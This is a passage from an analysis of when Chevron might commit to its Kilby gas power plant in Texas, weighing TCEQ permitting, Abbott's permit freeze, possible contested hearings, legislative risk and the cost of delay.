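An early commitment would let Chevron meet its year-end target whatever the commissioners do. It would also lock in the builder's price and crews. But it would not let Chevron pour turbine foundations, and the company can already order parts without committing.

A contested case hearing would make the early commitment expensive. Chevron might owe its builder for months of idle time, and a landowner with a valid hearing request could demand more to settle. Lenders would probably withhold funds, so Chevron would have to spend its own money.

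SpaceX took a similar risk near Brownsville when it installed turbines early, but it could have used those mobile turbines elsewhere, whereas foundations in the Reeves County desert would be worthless without a permit.

El Paso Electric may also have started early, at its customer's financial risk. Walton (2026), in *Texas PUC approves El Paso Electric’s $500M gas plant*, reported on December 4 that the plant would serve a Meta data center and start operating in 2027. That leaves at most about 13 months, so the utility had probably ordered equipment before the commission approved the plant. Meta must pay all of the plant's costs. Microsoft has agreed to buy Kilby's power, but nothing public suggests it would reimburse Chevron if Kilby never got its permit.

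### Committing in stages

Chevron's design allows it to commit to only part of the plant. In its June announcement, Chevron described "a phased, modular approach that enables incremental expansion over time". According to Global Energy Monitor's list, the 12 turbines planned for the first stage have a combined capacity of 373 megawatts, or 14 percent of what Microsoft has contracted for. Chevron could approve those first and keep the option of selling the large turbines.

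The opening stage would cost more than 14 percent of the total, because the roads, gas supply, water treatment and much of the electrical equipment have to be in place first. Microsoft is also unlikely to build a campus of about 2 gigawatts if it is promised only 373 megawatts. Lenders relying on a contract for the whole plant would want Chevron to commit to all of it.

A staged commitment could also confuse anyone watching for the decision. Chevron might release several hundred million dollars in December without calling it a final investment decision, or announce a decision that covers only the first turbines.

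Developers can also split their permits, and TCEQ approves small ones quickly. Many data center gas projects of up to 500 megawatts have received permits within a month, The Texas Tribune reported. Misae Gas Power applied on December 23 to install 206 generators totaling 519 megawatts outside San Antonio and received its permit 22 days later, while Kilby's application has taken 14 months.

If the commissioners sent Kilby to a hearing, Energy Forge One could try to get a separate permit for the 12 smaller turbines. But opponents would say it was splitting one large plant to avoid federal review, which federal rules restrict. Energy Forge One would have trouble answering them because TCEQ already has its application for the whole plant. It would also be applying just as Hinojosa took office.

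### Committing once TCEQ issues the permit

If the commissioners issue the permits on December 16, Chevron will have 15 days left in the year. That is enough time if its leaders have already approved the project subject to the permits, but very little if they still have to review the final construction price.

TCEQ approved Fermi's Project Matador, a larger plant than Kilby, at the same meeting where it denied the hearing requests. It issued air permits for more than 5,100 megawatts at the site near Amarillo on February 25, 2026, according to the Sierra Club's *Texas Environmental Agency Greenlights Nation's Largest Proposed Fossil Fuel Power Plant Complex* (2026).

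Matador's permit did not secure the project, which still had no customer in August. Neither did Pacifico's GW Ranch, which also has its air permits and aims to deliver power in the first half of 2027, according to Energy Central's *Texas approves ‘largest permitted data center campus’ in the U.S*. A developer without a customer has little reason to commit in full, even with a permit. Chevron found its customer before it had a permit, so a permit would bring Kilby much closer to construction than it brought either of those projects.

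Even after approval, a cautious lender might want to wait out the 25 days that opponents have to ask for a rehearing. That period would end on January 10 if the commissioners signed the order on the day of the meeting. The investment decision could therefore slip into 2027 for a routine legal reason.

### Waiting for the new governor and legislature

By June 2027 Chevron would know whether lawmakers had required union labor, restricted water contracts or given communities a say over sites. It might also know more about costs. Walton wrote that when the utility commission approved the El Paso plant, it called on lawmakers to address the cost issue. That plant will operate off the grid at first and could connect later. Chevron plans the same for Kilby, so a law written with El Paso in mind could affect Kilby too.

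Chevron also has more bargaining power before it commits. It claims Kilby would generate more than $10 billion in state and local tax revenue and support almost 2,000 jobs, according to Investing Daily's *Chevron’s Power Play in Texas Isn’t a Done Deal Yet*. A new governor might make concessions to keep the project, but would have less reason to once Chevron had started spending billions on it.

Delaying the investment makes sense only if Chevron already has the permit. It could then hold back most of its money until the session ends on May 31 and still start construction within the 18 months the permit allows. Without the permit, it would have to wait through a moratorium that might have no fixed end. So even if Chevron wanted to delay, it should want the commissioners to vote in December.

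The Republican Senate and the Democratic House might also fail to agree, in which case Chevron would have waited five months and still not know the rules.

### How much time the freeze took

Abbott's freeze lasted 56 days, from September 21 to November 16. If it delayed Kilby's application by the full 56 days, the commissioners would otherwise have considered the application on October 21, and Chevron would have had 71 days left in the year. October 21 is a plausible meeting date because it is four weeks before the November meeting, the same interval as between the November and December meetings.

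But 56 days is an upper estimate, and judging by the permit file, the real delay seems to have been shorter. Kilby's agenda item probably involves hearing requests, for which the Texas Administrative Code requires TCEQ's chief clerk to mail notice at least 35 days before the meeting. For the December 16 meeting, the deadline was November 11, when the freeze was still in force. So TCEQ staff were preparing Kilby's case while Abbott's order was stopping approvals, unless the agency had mailed notice for an earlier meeting before the freeze.

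An October 21 meeting would have required a notice by September 16, five days before Abbott's order. The 30-day period for hearing requests would have had to end by then, so staff would have had to mail their answers to public comments by about August 17, 68 days after the public meeting in Pecos. In the other air permit case with known dates, the answers took 111 days.

SL Energy applied for its gas plant permit in late August 2024, and TCEQ (2025) announced the executive director's decision about 11 months later, on July 24, 2025. At that pace, Kilby would have reached the same step around September 11, 2026. After the 30-day period for requesting a hearing, TCEQ would have had just enough time to give notice for the November 18 meeting.

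Kilby was not among the four permit applications on that day's agenda, according to Newsroom America's *TCEQ to Weigh Wastewater, Air Permit Requests and 21 Enforcement Orders* (2026). TCEQ had set the agenda by November 10, during the freeze. The freeze order may have kept Kilby off the agenda, or the paperwork may not have been ready.

| Assumption | Meeting without the freeze | Delay caused by the freeze | Days then left in 2026 |
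|---|---|---|---|
| The application stopped for the whole freeze | October 21 | 56 days | 71 |
| Kilby missed one meeting | November 18 | 28 days | 43 |
| Staff needed until December anyway | December 16 | None | 15 |

A delay of 28 days or less fits the known dates better than a 56-day delay. The date on the clerk's notice would help settle how long the delay was. A notice mailed before September 21 would be strong evidence that the freeze had removed Kilby from an earlier agenda.

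### Why a hearing would matter more

If the commissioners decide on December 16 to grant a contested case hearing, the final vote would probably come in late summer or autumn 2027. A mid-September vote would mean a delay of nine months, about five times the longest delay the freeze could have caused. Kilby would also still have no permit when Hinojosa takes office.

TCEQ does grant such hearings. In June 2026 it granted one to El Paso County over an air permit for Marathon's El Paso refinery (Oza, 2026, *Contested case hearing granted for Marathon air quality permit*). Granbury residents won another over Wolf Hollow III, a planned gas plant, according to Public Citizen's *TCEQ Grants Granbury Residents Challenge to Texas Energy Fund Methane Gas Plant*. The plant would share a site with a bitcoin mine that residents already blamed for health problems.

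Kilby has far fewer neighbors, so a hearing is less likely there, but even a small chance of one adds to the expected delay. A 10 percent chance of a nine-month delay, for example, would average out to 27 days, about as long as the wait for one more commission meeting.

A settlement with every opponent before December 16 might make the commissioners' vote unnecessary. In the SL Energy case, TCEQ told the public that the commissioners would consider the application unless everyone who had asked for a hearing or reconsideration withdrew their requests beforehand.

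### What a delay would cost

Money that arrives later is worth less, because the owner could have invested it in the meantime. At an illustrative return of 15 percent a year, close to the "mid-teens" that Chevron expects from Kilby, each dollar that arrives six months late is worth

1 ÷ 1.15^0.5 ≈ $0.93.

Delaying every cash flow by six months reduces the project's present value by about 7 percent. A 56-day delay would reduce it by about 2 percent, and a nine-month delay by about 10 percent.

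These percentages apply to the project's net value, which is what its income is worth today minus what its construction costs today. They are not percentages of the $7 billion price. Suppose that Kilby's income, after fuel and running costs, is worth $8 billion today and construction costs $7 billion. The net value is then $1 billion, and the effect of six months depends on what moves:

| What moves back six months | Change in value |
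|---|---|
| Income and all construction spending | Loss of about $70 million |
| Income only, because the finished plant cannot start | Loss of about $540 million |
| Construction spending only, because first power stays on schedule | Gain of up to about $470 million |

So Chevron loses much less by waiting to invest than by building a plant that then sits idle. The $8 billion is an assumption, but any similar figure would lead to the same conclusion.

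Waiting is somewhat more expensive because Chevron cannot postpone what it has already spent. If it has paid $1 billion of the $7 billion, for example, going ahead is now worth $2 billion, and delaying everything that remains by six months would cost about $135 million. Any penalties it owes Microsoft for late power would add to that cost.

Deciding later costs Chevron much less if first power still comes in 2028, because the income arrives on time and some of the spending happens later. The gain in the table is the most Chevron could get, since it cannot postpone all of the construction by six months and still finish on the same day. It might also have to pay for overtime and faster deliveries. Still, deciding in February 2027 instead of December 2026 might cost the company almost nothing if its builder could make up the two months.

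### How much slack the 2028 date may have

Chevron has promised first power in 2028 without naming a month, and that alone could give it up to a year. The latest date for starting construction depends on how long the builder needs to get the first turbines running:

| Construction time to first power | Latest start for power by June 30, 2028 | Latest start for power by December 31, 2028 |
|---|---|---|
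| 12 months | June 2027 | December 2027 |
| 18 months | December 2026 | June 2027 |
| 24 months | June 2026, already past | December 2026 |

Large combined-cycle plants usually take two and a half to three years to build. Small turbines like those planned for Kilby's first stage arrive largely assembled, so 12 to 18 months is a reasonable estimate for them. Chevron originally planned to decide early in 2026 and have the plant operating in 2027, which allowed a similar range of 10 months to almost two years.

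On those estimates, Chevron could probably decide as late as June 2027 and still deliver some power in 2028. But it also needs the permit before it can build. A hearing that lasted until September 2027 would leave about 15 months before the end of 2028, so Chevron could deliver power that year only if construction went quickly.

Turbine deliveries could remove some of this slack. Chevron does not appear to have said when the turbines will arrive, but it ordered the large ones between mid-2024 and early 2025. If delivery takes three to four years, they will reach Texas between mid-2027 and early 2029. That would suit a plant that starts on smaller turbines and grows through 2031. If the first large turbines arrived before their foundations were ready, Chevron would have to pay to store them.

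The slack in the opening stage may be why Droog could acknowledge a slowdown in October and still expect power by 2028.

### Why the decision might slip into 2027

When Semafor published its report on October 1, the freeze was a good reason to expect a delay. Abbott had told TCEQ to wait for the audits, and ERCOT had already announced that its audit would finish in December, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. If TCEQ followed the order, it would not issue a permit until the last weeks of the year.

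The freeze was also political. On October 7, while it was in force, Abbott announced a state loan for a gas plant of more than 450 megawatts in Reeves County, the same county as Kilby, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Gov. Abbott Announces Texas Energy Fund Loan* (2026). So he did not object to burning more gas there, and Kilby had to wait because its customer was a data center.

But Abbott lifted the freeze earlier than Semafor's readers could have expected, so the freeze can explain only a short delay. If it held up the permit by 56 days and everything else was ready, a decision made by February 25, 2027 could have come in 2026 without it. If Kilby missed one meeting because of the freeze, the cutoff would be January 28. The freeze alone would not explain a decision in April.

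The few weeks lost in the autumn would matter a great deal only if the commissioners postpone Kilby in December and do not vote before Hinojosa takes office, because her moratorium could then delay the permit for months. If the commission keeps to its four-week pattern, it will meet only once between the December meeting and January 19, on January 13.

Unfinished construction contracts could explain a delay just as well. Contracts signed in late December or January would support this, unless the builder had refused to fix a price until the permit arrived. In that case the state would have delayed the contracts too.

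Ordinary permit procedure is at least as likely as the freeze to have caused the delay. TCEQ's staff may have needed until early October to answer the comments, and handling the hearing requests and giving notice would then have taken about two more months. On that timetable, the commissioners would have considered Kilby in December even without Abbott's letter.

Fear of future rules is harder to detect, because Chevron could keep it private. It probably played little part in October, when Abbott still led in the polls. Since the election it has become a better reason to hold back money, but also a strong reason to get the permit quickly. If Chevron had its permit and contracts in December and still waited for the legislature to adjourn, fear of future rules would be the most likely explanation.

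| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Permit freeze | A TCEQ notice or internal schedule for an October or November meeting that the order canceled | Answers to comments mailed only in October because staff were still writing them |
| Unfinished contracts | Price talks that continue after TCEQ issues the permit | A full construction contract signed in October |
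| Ordinary permit procedure | A hearing, or lenders who insist on waiting for the rehearing deadline | A file that was ready for the commissioners before September 21 |
| Fear of future rules | Chevron holds its permit and contracts but waits for the legislature | A full commitment soon after the permit |

On the evidence so far, the freeze probably delayed Kilby by a month at most. That could move Chevron's decision from late December to January, but only if the company had its contracts and financing ready. A delay into the spring would more likely come from a hearing, the contracts or a choice to wait for the legislature.
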